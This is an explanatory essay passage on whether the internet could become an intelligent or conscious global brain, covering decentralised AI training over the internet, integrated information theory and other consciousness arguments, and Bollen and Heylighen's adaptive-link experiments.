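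Mayer-Kress and Barczys also predicted brief bursts of synchronised activity, and in 1994 they had a recent example. About 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries, working with students at MIT, had spent eight months cracking RSA-129, a code that was based on a 129-digit number and that many had thought unbreakable. Mayer-Kress and Barczys described this as coherent global activity. It was also a planned project in which people divided up the work and collected the results.

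Much larger bursts are now routine. Millions of phones install the same update overnight, and criminals direct huge numbers of hijacked devices at one website at once. In each case a common cause outside the network explains the timing. Even in a brain, synchrony does not guarantee thought. During an epileptic seizure, many nerve cells fire together, and the person may be unable to think or respond.

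Mayer-Kress and Barczys's clearest measurement was of delay. They used a standard command called ping to time a packet of data on a round trip from Urbana, Illinois. It took 70 milliseconds to Berkeley, 300 to a university in Germany and 500 to one in Japan. They expected worldwide delays to fall towards a limit of about 150 milliseconds set by the speed of light, and they were largely right. The round trip to Berkeley now typically takes about 50 milliseconds and the one to Japan about 150.

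Network delays can't fall much further, because light travels through glass fibre at only about 200,000 kilometres a second. A signal to the far side of the Earth and back covers 40,000 kilometres, which takes at least 200 milliseconds. By Mayer-Kress and Barczys's figures, a signal between nerve cells that fire in rhythm makes the round trip in about 25 milliseconds. In that time light can go out and back along only 2,500 kilometres of cable, roughly the distance from London to Moscow. A planet-wide brain would therefore have to think more slowly than a human one. That wouldn't make thought impossible, but it rules out the match in timing that Mayer-Kress and Barczys hoped for.

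### What a count leaves out

Mayer-Kress and Barczys set four conditions for the awakening, and by far the hardest to meet is that the connections must be of the right kind. If someone could reconnect the nerve cells of a living brain at random, keeping the same number of cells, synapses and signals, the brain would still meet the other three conditions, which concern quantity, but the person would lose all their knowledge and abilities.

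A brain gets the right connections largely through feedback. When a small child reaches for a cup and misses, signals from the eyes and hand indicate the error, and some of the synapses that produced the movement become stronger or weaker, so the next attempt is slightly better. Other cells release dopamine when an outcome is better than expected, which tends to strengthen the connections that were active just before. After years of such corrections, the strengths of the connections store a record of what has worked. Evolution provided the starting point through a similar but slower process, since animals whose nervous systems worked less well left fewer young.

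The internet has feedback too, but it concerns delivery. The sending computer slows down when packets go missing, and routers find another path when a cable breaks. These adjustments are the same whether the packets contain a correct proof or a false rumour. Another billion machines would add traffic, but no information about which messages were right. People supply some of that information when they click, link and rate things, but it changes nothing unless someone writes software to use it.

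### Whether "emergence" explains anything

Defenders of the threshold argument can reply that nobody designed the human mind either, and that it emerged from cells that understand nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, criticized the use of "emergence" as an explanation in a 2007 post, *The Futility of Emergence*. He accepted that intelligence arises from nerve cells, but objected that people who call it "emergent" often feel they have explained it when they have only said that it comes from its parts, which is true of almost everything.

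Yudkowsky suggested testing a sentence such as "human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" by deleting the word "emergent". The sentence's predictions stay the same, and replacing "emergent" with "magical" doesn't change them either. A real explanation would describe how the parts interact and rule out some results that would otherwise be possible.

The best reply from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, is that some theories of emergence do this very well. In 1960 the Hungarian mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out what happens when someone adds links at random between a large number of points. Let *c* be the average number of links per point, and *S* the share of all points in the largest connected cluster. A point lies outside that cluster only if none of its links leads into it, which has a probability of about *e*^(−*cS*).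 This gives the equation

*S* = 1 − *e*^(−*cS*).

While *c* is below 1, the only solution is zero, and the network consists of small fragments. Just above 1, a giant cluster appears. It contains about 58% of the points when *c* is 1.5 and 94% when *c* is 3. The cluster is a property of the whole network and not of any single link, and it appears as suddenly as the change Mayer-Kress and Barczys predicted. But in a large network the threshold depends on the average number of links per point, not on the number of points, so it is the same for a million points as for ten billion. The property that emerges is a path between almost any two points, which the internet's builders provided from the start.

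In 1982 the American physicist John Hopfield proposed a model closer to the brain. Its simple units are either on or off, and each pair is joined by a connection of adjustable strength. To store a pattern, the model strengthens the connections between units that are in the same state and weakens those between units in different states. If the units are then set to a damaged copy of the pattern, each one repeatedly switches to whichever state its connections favour, and the network usually settles into the original. This ability, called associative memory, emerges from the network as a whole, since no single unit stores a pattern. The theory also predicts that recall breaks down when a large network of this type holds more than about 14 random patterns for every hundred units.

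Yudkowsky accepted saying that something "emerges from" its parts if a specific model follows, and Hopfield's model meets that standard. But the model's memory comes from the rule that sets the strengths of its connections. With random strengths, the same units would recall nothing useful. Complexity science therefore supports the idea of emergence but not the forecast, because neither Russell nor Mayer-Kress and Barczys had a rule by which the internet's connections would come to hold knowledge.

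### Jobs that split into pieces

Even if the internet doesn't wake up by itself, it might serve as the hardware for a mind that someone programmed. John Gage of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, coined the slogan "The network is the computer" in 1984. Kelly thought it summed up the web's destiny, and it is accurate for some computing tasks.

In 1999 the University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home, which sent small portions of radio-telescope recordings to volunteers' home computers to be searched for signals from other civilisations. Folding@home similarly uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak, according to Epoch AI, it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Developers who want to train AI over the internet see such projects as forerunners, and *gpt home why the future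 of training is decentralized*, published by Gensyn, a company in the field, draws ideas from them.

These projects succeeded because their computers hardly needed to communicate with one another. A home computer can search one stretch of radio noise without any other computer's results. It contacts the project only to fetch work and return results, so a slow connection does little harm. Together the volunteers' machines do a great deal of calculation, but not as part of a shared thought.

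### Three hours or a sixth of a second

Training an AI model is much harder to divide among machines. The model's behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts to fit large amounts of data. When many machines share the work, each usually holds a copy of the model, processes different data and calculates an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the parameters. The machines must average their updates before the next step, or the copies will no longer match.

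A model with 70 billion parameters is modest in size for 2026. At two bytes per parameter, one update comes to 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. A good home connection of 100 megabits a second takes 11,200 seconds to send it, or a little over three hours. The fastest links between chips inside a data centre carry 900 gigabytes a second, which is 72,000 times as fast, and take about 0.16 seconds. A training run requires a great many such updates.

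A common averaging method moves about twice as much data, which would double both times. Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each update would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports the same problem on a smaller scale, in tests where several machines shared the work of reading long texts for a model with only 800 million parameters. With ordinary methods, training ran more than 20 times slower over links of 300 megabits a second than over a data-centre network of 100 gigabits a second. The researchers estimated that the slow version would take more than 150 days, and did not finish it. When they compressed the messages between machines,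 the model learned as well as it did in a data centre.

Unreliable machines add to the difficulty. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. In a conventional run, one failed chip can stop all the others, and the operators then restart from a saved copy. Operators can tolerate an interruption every three hours in a data center with spare parts, but on the internet participants may leave every few minutes.

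### Training with less communication

Engineers have found ways to greatly reduce the traffic. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each machine, or group of machines, trains its own copy for many steps before synchronizing with the rest. They found that up to 500 steps could pass between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. At that interval, the average communication time for the model with 70 billion parameters would fall from three hours a step to about 22 seconds.

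DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more groups join. Going from one group to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the computing power, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. If that trend continued, a training run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much calculation as one in a data centre.

The largest finished model trained over the internet appears to be Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, had participants exchange updates infrequently and compress them heavily. Each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update and kept the remainder to add to later updates. Each number sent took two bits, plus twelve to mark its position, so every group of 4,096 took 896 bits instead of the usual 131,072, or about 146 times fewer. The participants computed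 for 20 minutes at a time, then communicated for an average of 70 seconds.

Anyone with suitable equipment could join, and at least 70 participants did during the run, though no more than 20 contributed to any one update. To deal with free riders, Lidin and colleagues used a program that tested samples of the updates to see whether they reduced the model's errors, marked down participants who seemed to be copying others, and chose whose work to include. The organisers had to build feedback from success and error into the system because the network did not provide it.

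The resulting model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre and released in 2023. It did worse than Llama 2 on some tests of everyday reasoning. In his newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) compared it to a standard model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

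Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are expensive data-centre chips, so the word "internet" may give the wrong idea of the participants. Covenant-72B is evidence that small data centres can cooperate over ordinary connections, but it is weak evidence about the billions of phones and laptops in Kelly's Machine.

Avraham and colleagues came closer to that picture with Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Training ran for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, and a few of the operators' own. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model was split into seven consecutive stages, and each contributor's machine held only one stage and passed compressed results to the next. Per unit of computing power, the system processed text at 63% of the rate of a data centre.

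Of these projects, Pluralis-8B is the most like a program that exists only across a network, since no contributor had the whole model. It still depended on a central service, which decided who could join and assigned each new machine to a stage. An earlier project also relied on volunteers. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), they used consumer hardware to finish a training run in 22 days in 2021. The same run would have taken a standard machine with eight data-centre processors more than three months.

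### How far behind the data centres

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a training run as six operations per parameter per token. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which by this rule took nearly 5 × 10²³ operations, compared with about 2.6 × 10²² for Pluralis-8B.

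At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not close that gap, because its computing total falls within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs. The computing used to train leading models has recently grown about fivefold a year, so the gap between Covenant-72B and the leading models of late 2026 is probably wider. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise finds the results most promising for models of a few billion parameters.

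Training over the internet is growing faster, by about 20 times a year since 2020. If both trends continued, it would catch up in five or six years, but Epoch AI doubts that developers can gather enough computing power for it this decade. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026), a blog post from the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, described a plan for a model with more than ten times as many parameters as Covenant-72B. The plan does not seem to have produced a finished model by early December.

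Volunteers could in principle provide a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home at its peak speed could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what training GPT-4 required. But that figure doesn't include the exchange of updates between machines, which Folding@home never had to do on that scale.

Large companies train single models across several distant sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet, and notes that some leading models, including versions of Google's Gemini, were trained in more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* says the appeal is electricity, because several medium-sized sites are easier to supply than one enormous one. The company owns all the machines and can join them with its own fibre. But Epoch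 AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will begin to limit training runs even inside data centres at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 40,000 times as many as Covenant-72B's training used.

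## Whether the internet could be conscious

A network could be highly intelligent without being conscious. Philosophers usually call a thing conscious if it feels like something to be that thing, and behaviour is a poor guide to whether a thing is conscious. The neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2015) point out in *Consciousness* that a sleepwalker can walk and speak while probably experiencing nothing, whereas a dreamer may lie still during a vivid experience.

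Forecasters who wrote of the network "waking up" rarely separated consciousness from intelligence. Peter Russell declined to call the new level of evolution he predicted consciousness, because he expected something far beyond it. Kevin Kelly separated the two in a 2008 essay that tried to turn the idea of a global brain into claims that evidence could refute.

### Kelly's four grades

In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, Kelly arranged the possible claims about his planet-wide Machine into levels, and he thought the Machine would pass through them in order.

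| Grade | Evidence Kelly looked for | His prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured superorganism | A clear boundary, growth, and energy use per kilogram close to that of living cells | Further growth |
| Autonomous superorganism | Self-repair, self-defence or control of its own goals | More feedback loops and more self-managing traffic |
| Autonomous and smart | Learning, such as Google's software learning to spell from its users | More languages, more answers, and a Machine that is harder to turn off |
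| Autonomous and conscious | A working map of itself, including what lies inside and outside | Such a map, with a sense of "otherness" |

Kelly suspected that the Machine had passed the first two grades and was entering the third. His evidence for autonomy was thin. He noted that internet traffic, unlike old telephone traffic, comes in bursts of every size, and thought this might be a sign of self-government. But researchers in the 1990s had already traced much of the pattern to the sizes of the files people send, many of them small and a few enormous. He also cited a 2002 study of some 300 million packets, the small units in which the internet carries data. About 5% of the malformed packets had no known cause. Kelly wondered whether the network had created some of them itself, but an unidentified software fault would explain them just as well.

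Many of Kelly's predictions for the smart grade came true, since online services now translate more languages and answer more questions. But he said a Machine could do all this without being conscious.

Kelly suggested testing the Machine for consciousness by disturbing its map of itself and seeing whether the rest of the Machine was disturbed. Something similar happened by accident in October 2021, when a faulty command at Facebook withdrew the routes by which other networks reached it, and its services went offline for about six hours. The internet's routing tables are a partial map of itself, and damage to them plainly affects the rest, but that is no reason to think the internet felt anything. Going further than Kelly did requires a theory of which physical systems have experiences.

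### What integrated information theory measures

The theory most often applied to the internet is integrated information theory, or IIT. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin, developed it, and Christof Koch is its best-known advocate. Tononi and Koch start from features that every experience seems to have, then ask what a physical system would need to have them. One such feature is unity. Someone who reads "honeymoon" has a single experience, not one of "honey" and another of "moon". They infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be a unit, with parts that affect one another so much that dividing it would lose something. They call their measure of this unity Φ (phi).

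A simplified example uses two switches wired together, each either up or down. At every tick, each switch takes the position the other had one tick earlier. If the left switch is now up and the right one down, the left must have been down and the right up. The present state therefore identifies one of four possible earlier states, which is two bits of information. If the wires are cut and each switch receives random signals instead, the present state gives no information about the earlier one, so both bits are lost.

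In another pair, each switch keeps its own position. The pair's present state also identifies which of four possible earlier states came before it, but a cut between the switches changes nothing because neither affects the other. The two pairs have the same number of parts and carry the same amount of information, yet only the pair whose switches affect each other is integrated. The full calculation also covers effects, examines every combination of parts, and measures Φ at the cut that makes the least difference.

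Tononi and Koch use the same reasoning to explain why people who lose most of the cerebellum to a stroke or injury don't report any loss of consciousness, though they slur their speech and walk unsteadily. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, but it consists of small modules that work largely independently. The cortex has far fewer cells, but its specialised regions interact quickly and strongly.

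Experiments give the theory some support. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex of a conscious person, it sets off a complex pattern of activity across a wide area. In deep sleep or under general anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes uniform. This is good evidence that consciousness in people depends on communication across the cortex, but weaker evidence that consciousness is the same thing as Φ, since other theories also predict that dependence.

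IIT also has an exclusion rule, under which only the system with the highest Φ is conscious when systems overlap. Tononi and Koch illustrate it with five small groups of parts, each with a Φ of 0.19, that interact weakly to form a larger system with a Φ of 0.03. Each group would have a small amount of experience, and the larger system would have none. Two people in conversation likewise remain two minds, because each brain is far more integrated than the pair.

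Tononi and Koch predict that if engineers linked two people's brains so closely that the pair had a higher Φ than either brain alone, both individual minds would disappear and a new "Über-mind" would replace them. Valentin Turchin hoped for a union of this kind. But under the exclusion rule, people whose brains were parts of a conscious global brain would not be conscious themselves.

### Koch and Tononi on the internet

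Koch was at first open to the idea that the internet might be conscious. In Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012), he said that "even today" it might feel like something to be the internet, partly because it had more transistors than a brain has synapses. He speculated that a large power failure might be its equivalent of pain. In another interview, quoted by Gizmodo, he suggested that it might feel sad one day and happy another. He also told Slate that the possibility of a conscious internet did not worry him.

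In a 2013 interview with *Wired*, which Carvalho quoted on a mailing list, Koch said the comparison with the brain depended on how integrated the internet was. A brain's cells are connected all the time, whereas computers on the internet use packet switching, in which they split each message into packets, send these over shared lines and then handle other traffic. But he repeated that on his version of panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of the physical world, it feels like something to be the internet.

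Two years later, he and Tononi were much more negative. They considered treating each computer as a single part that is either on or off. If each computer became more or less likely to be on depending on how many "on" signals reached it, engineers could in principle arrange the network to have a high Φ, but Tononi and Koch wrote that this was "certainly not the way the Internet works right now". They also considered treating the transistors as the parts. Each transistor in a digital chip is directly connected to only a few others, so they expected even one computer to break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, and thought a large system spanning several computers was even less likely.

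Packet switching may not be the decisive problem, because Φ depends on what the parts could do to one another. Even a silent nerve cell counts if its firing would have made a difference. Modularity is a greater obstacle. A laptop's next step depends almost entirely on its own memory and programs, and the laptop keeps working when its owner switches off the Wi-Fi. Cutting the network would therefore barely change how most machines work from one moment to the next, just as a cut between the self-copying switches changes nothing.

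If any part of the internet had a higher Φ than the whole, the exclusion rule in integrated information theory would leave the whole with no experience, not even a dim one. Nobody has calculated these values, so this is a judgment based on the network's design.

### Objections to the theory

Tononi and Koch accept that nobody can calculate Φ exactly for any realistic system. Even a roundworm's 302 nerve cells can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also leave open whether their starting assumptions about experience are complete, and whether the physical requirements they derive from those assumptions are the only ones possible.

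In 2014 the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that some very simple arrangements of logic gates, which do nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain if they were large enough. Tononi accepted the result and argued that such an arrangement would be conscious. So even if engineers rebuilt the internet to have a high Φ, it might be conscious without being intelligent.

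Another objection concerns whether the theory can be tested. A network with feedback loops can have a high Φ, while one whose signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero. Yet Tononi and Koch acknowledge that a large enough forward-only network could closely imitate the behaviour of one with loops. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that this makes the theory either false or untestable, because experimenters learn about people's experiences from what they say and do. Defenders reply that scientists can test the theory on human brains, where reports are reliable, and then extend it to other systems.

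In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience, and others thought the charge unfair. In 2025, a large experiment designed jointly by supporters of IIT and of a rival theory produced results that conflicted with important predictions of both.

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) criticizes the exclusion rule in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. He imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the electorate becomes more integrated than a single brain. Under the rule, at some exact point one more postal vote would make every voter lose consciousness, although they would all go on talking and acting as before. He also asks why Tononi, who grants a trace of experience to a light sensor with a memory, should find it absurd to grant one to a group.

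### The United States as a test case

Schwitzgebel's argument concerns materialism, the view that people are conscious because the matter they are made of is organised in the right way. Most materialists believe rabbits are conscious, and they would probably say the same of aliens that talked and behaved like people but had very different bodies.

He then describes two such aliens. One is a squid-like creature whose brain is spread among a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light. The other looks like a woolly mammoth but has ten million insects in place of nerve cells. If both are conscious, a mind can be spread across separate parts, and those parts can be smaller creatures. Materialists then cannot rule out that a nation is conscious merely because its members are separate animals.

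Schwitzgebel argues that the United States behaves as a conscious animal does, in that it reacts to threats, pursues goals, counts its own members in a census and tells other countries what it intends. Its members have about as many connections with one another as the nerve cells in a brain do, around 10¹⁴, on a generous estimate that counts light reaching people's eyes from surroundings that other people have shaped. He does not think the number of connections alone is enough, and relies more on the nation's organised behaviour.

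Several philosophers sent Schwitzgebel objections to the idea that a nation could be conscious. Fred Dretske argued that a nation's representations of the world depend on the conscious states of others, as a thermometer's reading depends on people to interpret it. Schwitzgebel answered that citizens are parts of the nation, not outside users of it. Daniel Dennett thought that calling a nation conscious was more misleading than false, because it invites people to imagine something too much like a human mind. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a nation's abilities may come mostly from its people's own abilities and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel replied that specialised subsystems also do much of the work in a rabbit's brain and then share their results.

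François Kammerer offered a narrower rule in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* (2015). Roughly, it holds that a group is not conscious if it behaves like a conscious being only because its members consciously think about the group. The rule excludes a nation whose citizens think about their country, but not the mammoth, whose insects know nothing about it.

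In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) replied with the case of Leo, who monitors video of an ocean trench for a conscious group. One day Leo is depressed and keeps working only because he knows the group needs him. Under Kammerer's rule, the group might stop seeing the trench that day and start again when Leo cheers up, even though his work never changes.

Chalmers's suggestion seems the most damaging to the idea of a global brain, because much of what people accomplish online comes from what they already know and can do, and the network mainly helps them find one another. Schwitzgebel's argument also fits humanity less well than it fits a nation. He accepted, in reply to Dennett, that humanity as a whole may lack the range of behaviour he attributes to the United States. Humanity has no army, budget or foreign policy, and the internet has not given it any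 of these. Schwitzgebel was also unsure whether he had shown that the United States is conscious, had challenged materialists to explain why it is not, or had given reasons to distrust theories of mind that claim to cover every case.

### Schneider's argument about people wired into a global brain

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the American philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) asks whether people are becoming parts of such a system. Her argument has four premises:

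1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent". This includes "savant systems", which far exceed people in some ways and fall short in others. Schneider thinks that chatbots already qualify.
2. At least one hyperintelligent system becomes a global brain. It adapts, has a worldwide presence on the internet, and includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines. Her example is a more tightly joined version of Google's services.
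3. People become two-way nodes, which both send information to the system and respond to what it returns. Schneider thinks social media users already do this, without brain implants.
4. If the other premises are true, people connected in this way are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that these people become part of a global brain. Schneider was unsure whether the second premise was already true, partly because governments might have systems the public cannot see. If it was not, she expected it to become true within five to ten years.

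The argument depends on its last premise more than it seems to. A customer who argues with a bank by telephone also exchanges information with it, and both sides adjust, but the customer does not become part of the bank. Schneider's definition of a global brain is also broad enough to include a system that one company fully controls. Her conclusion could therefore be true of a set of commercial products, even if the single worldwide mind that forecasters expected in the 1990s never emerged.

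A global brain would not necessarily be conscious. Schneider says she is not claiming that it would have feelings, consciousness or self-awareness, and she recommends waiting to see whether AI can be conscious at all.

### What a functional theory would require

Functional theories identify consciousness with a function that a system performs, whatever the system is made of. One of the best known is global workspace theory, which the American psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Emerge from a Data Broadcast* introduces it by noting that a person who becomes conscious of a face in a crowd can keep it in mind for a short while. According to the theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously and compete for a workspace with very little capacity. The winning process's information stays there briefly and goes out to all the others,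 so that memory, speech and planning can use it together.

A network with a workspace would need a bottleneck of this kind, and its parts would have to use whatever passed through the bottleneck to guide the behaviour of the whole. The internet broadcasts very well but has no such bottleneck. Billions of people can watch a World Cup final while billions of other messages travel undisturbed. The viewers then react separately, and nothing combines their reactions into a common plan or memory.

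Francis Heylighen regards consciousness as extra control over which processes get the most resources. In an article reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, he describes becoming conscious as "more a matter of fine-tuning" than a leap to another level. He speculates that a self-aware internet would constantly reorganise itself and fill gaps in its own knowledge. Wikipedia's editors already list and write missing articles, but this relies on people to notice the gaps and decide what deserves attention.

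Dennett, who also held a functional view, told Slate that the internet could be the physical basis of a planetary mind. But he thought it "unlikely in the extreme" that the internet was conscious, because engineers had designed it for other purposes and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were organised like a mind. The physicist Sean Carroll similarly saw nothing like natural selection that would push the internet towards consciousness.

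Programmers could try to supply the missing organisation by writing software that gives a network a workspace. If a functional theory is correct, that might make the network conscious. Tononi and Koch would disagree, because they hold that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer would experience next to nothing, just as a simulated star does not bend space around the machine. In their view, engineers would need to change the network's physical connections. A network reorganised in software and one reorganised in hardware might behave identically, so observers could not tell from their behaviour who was right.

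## Whether web links could learn as synapses do

Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen, at the Free University of Brussels, proposed rules by which a network could learn and tried them out on volunteers. The argument from sheer numbers had lacked such rules. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, complained that the web "evolves, but does not adapt". People constantly added pages, but each designer chose links by personal judgement, often poorly, and the web had nothing like the feedback that corrects a brain's connections.

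Bollen and Heylighen based their remedy on an idea from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs*, they compare links between documents to synapses and propose that a link should grow stronger each time a reader follows it. Readers would then improve the web by using it, without the central editors that H. G. Wells wanted for his World Brain.

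### Three rules

An ordinary web page either has a link to another page or does not. Bollen and Heylighen gave every possible link a numerical strength and showed readers the strongest links first. Three rules changed the strengths:

1. Frequency: when a reader goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
2. Transitivity: when a reader goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5, even if no page has shown that link before.
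3. Symmetry: when a reader goes from A to B, the reverse link from B to A gains 0.3.

Suppose a reader starts at a page for the word "mind", clicks on "thought" and then on "idea". Five links change.

| Link | Rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mind → thought | Frequency | 1 |
| Thought → idea | Frequency | 1 |
| Mind → idea | Transitivity | 0.5 |
| Thought → mind | Symmetry | 0.3 |
| Idea → thought | Symmetry | 0.3 |

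In their experiments, every link began with a small random strength below 0.1, so a single reader's detour puts "idea" ahead of every word that nobody has yet reached from "mind". The next reader to visit "mind" sees "idea" near the top of the list. If that reader clicks on it, the link's strength rises to about 1.5 and overtakes that of the link to "thought", which is still about 1.

Transitivity and symmetry create new links, and frequency strengthens the ones readers use. A reader who goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" creates a link from "cat" to "cheese", but if later readers ignore it, other links soon outrank it. Together the rules can also connect words that nobody has connected. If readers often go from "week" to "day", symmetry builds up a link from "day" to "week". Someone who then goes from "evening" to "day" to "week" creates a link from "evening" to "week". Bollen and Heylighen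 admitted that the values 0.5 and 0.3 were largely arbitrary but did not think the exact figures mattered much.

### A web of 150 words

To test the rules, they built a miniature web of 150 pages. The content of each page was a single word, taken from the 150 most common nouns in a large collection of British texts. Each page listed the ten words with the strongest links, and a reader who liked none of them could ask for ten more. Volunteers had to choose the word with "a clear and intuitive association" and stop when they were tired, according to the instructions on Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment*.

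They ran the experiment twice in 1995, first with frequency and transitivity only, then with symmetry as well. The abstract of their paper mentions several thousand participants, but the body gives just over 600 for each run, or about 1,200 in all. Even the lower figure is an estimate. Bollen and Heylighen explain in *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* that people made about ten choices per visit, and that they assumed most people came only once. On that basis, the second run's roughly 6,000 requests would have come from about 600 people, but the first run's 4,600 would have come from only about 460.

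Both networks were fairly well organised after about 2,500 choices, although they had some 22,500 possible links. At the start, the list under "mind" began with "table", "order", "figure", "party" and "question". After volunteers had made 600 choices across the whole network, it began with "thought", "idea" and "research", though "light" and "law" remained further down the list. After 4,200 choices, the top five were "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view" and "education". At least six of the 20 strongest links in the second run had gained strength through transitivity or symmetry before readers began to choose them directly.

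The words also formed groups that nobody had programmed. One contained "age", "century", "day", "evening" and other words for time, and another contained "building", "office", "work" and "room". The groups from the two runs overlapped by 76%, although each run started with different random link strengths and used different volunteers. The link strengths in the two final networks had a correlation of 0.58, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This suggests that the structure came mostly from what English speakers have in common, but Bollen and Heylighen warned that two runs were too few to be sure.

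They called the main fault the "attractor effect". Words with many incoming links drew more readers, whose clicks strengthened the paths to those words and created shortcuts. In the first run, almost every path soon ended in one cluster of closely linked words. Readers seldom reached the words outside it, so those words gained few good links. Symmetry reduced the problem in the second run by creating links out of the cluster, but a third of the grouped words still belonged to one large group about thought and knowledge.

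Since Bollen and Heylighen had no independent record of their volunteers' associations, they also wrote a program that browsed according to a known table of associations. It trained 20 networks, making 3,000 choices for each. The trained networks had an average correlation of 0.82 with the table, so the rules copy associations fairly faithfully.

The experiments are good evidence that simple rules can collect a crowd's associations without an editor. But the volunteers already knew that "thought" goes with "mind", and a psychologist could have learned the same things from a word-association test. Bollen and Heylighen also did not measure whether the reorganised network helped anyone find information faster, which was the practical reason for building it.

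### The dog that licks mirrors

In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996), Heylighen and Bollen forecast that a web with such rules would first learn, then think, and then discover things that nobody had told it. They expected these three stages to be metasystem transitions of the kind Valentin Turchin had described.

In the thinking stage, the web would answer questions by spreading activation, a search method in which interest in one item passes along weighted links to related items. Heylighen and Bollen imagined an owner whose dog keeps licking a mirror, and who searches for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" to learn whether this is normal or a sign of disease. An ordinary keyword search will find the answer if vets have described a mirror-licking syndrome, but not if the explanation is in a document about animals that like to touch glass, which contains none of the three words.

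Spreading activation could reach that document in two steps. The search gives each of the owner's words an activation of, say, 1. Suppose "dog" has a link to "animal", "mirror" to "glass" and "licking" to "touching", each with a strength of 0.5. The three new words then receive 0.5 each. If each has a link of strength 0.4 to the document about animals and glass, the document receives 0.2 from each, or 0.6 in all. A document about window repairs linked only from "glass" receives 0.2, so it ranks lower. The process continues until a good answer appears or the activation becomes too weak.

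The method worked on the network of 150 words. Heylighen reports in *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web* that the clue words "control" and "society" led to "government", while "building", "work" and "paper" led to "office". On the real web, activation would soon spread over a huge number of pages and require too much computing. Heylighen suggested limiting the search to pages found by a keyword search and their immediate neighbours. In the 1996 design, small programs travelling from site to site would have carried the activation.

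In the discovery stage, the web would look for general rules in what it had stored. If most documented mirror-licking dogs had a certain nervous disease, it might infer that the licking was a symptom, even if no vet had noticed. But vets mostly write about dogs that are ill, so the published cases could suggest a connection with disease even if thousands of healthy dogs lick mirrors too.

Heylighen and Bollen thought they had overcome the main obstacles to artificial intelligence. Earlier researchers had tried to write down common sense as precise rules, but now millions of web users would supply knowledge without being asked to formalise it. Web users did supply the knowledge, as the pair expected, but it did not end up in the links between pages.

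### Why the open web did not get the rules

Bollen and Heylighen said that their system could not run on the web as it was. When a reader follows a link, the browser can send the new site the address of the page the reader came from, which is enough for symmetry. Transitivity also requires the address of the page before that, and a way for the third page's server to notify the first page's server. They proposed changing the web's basic protocol to allow this. Another difficulty was that authors write links into the text of a page. Bollen and Heylighen admired Hyper-G, a competing system that stored links separately, but it never caught on.

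The protocol later moved in the opposite direction. Since about 2020 the main browsers have, by default, told other sites only which site a reader came from, not which page, to protect privacy. Links still don't change until somebody edits them, even if the page they point to has gone. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of a sample of pages from 2013 had disappeared within ten years. Under Bollen and Heylighen's rules, links to such pages would have dropped below better links as readers stopped following them.

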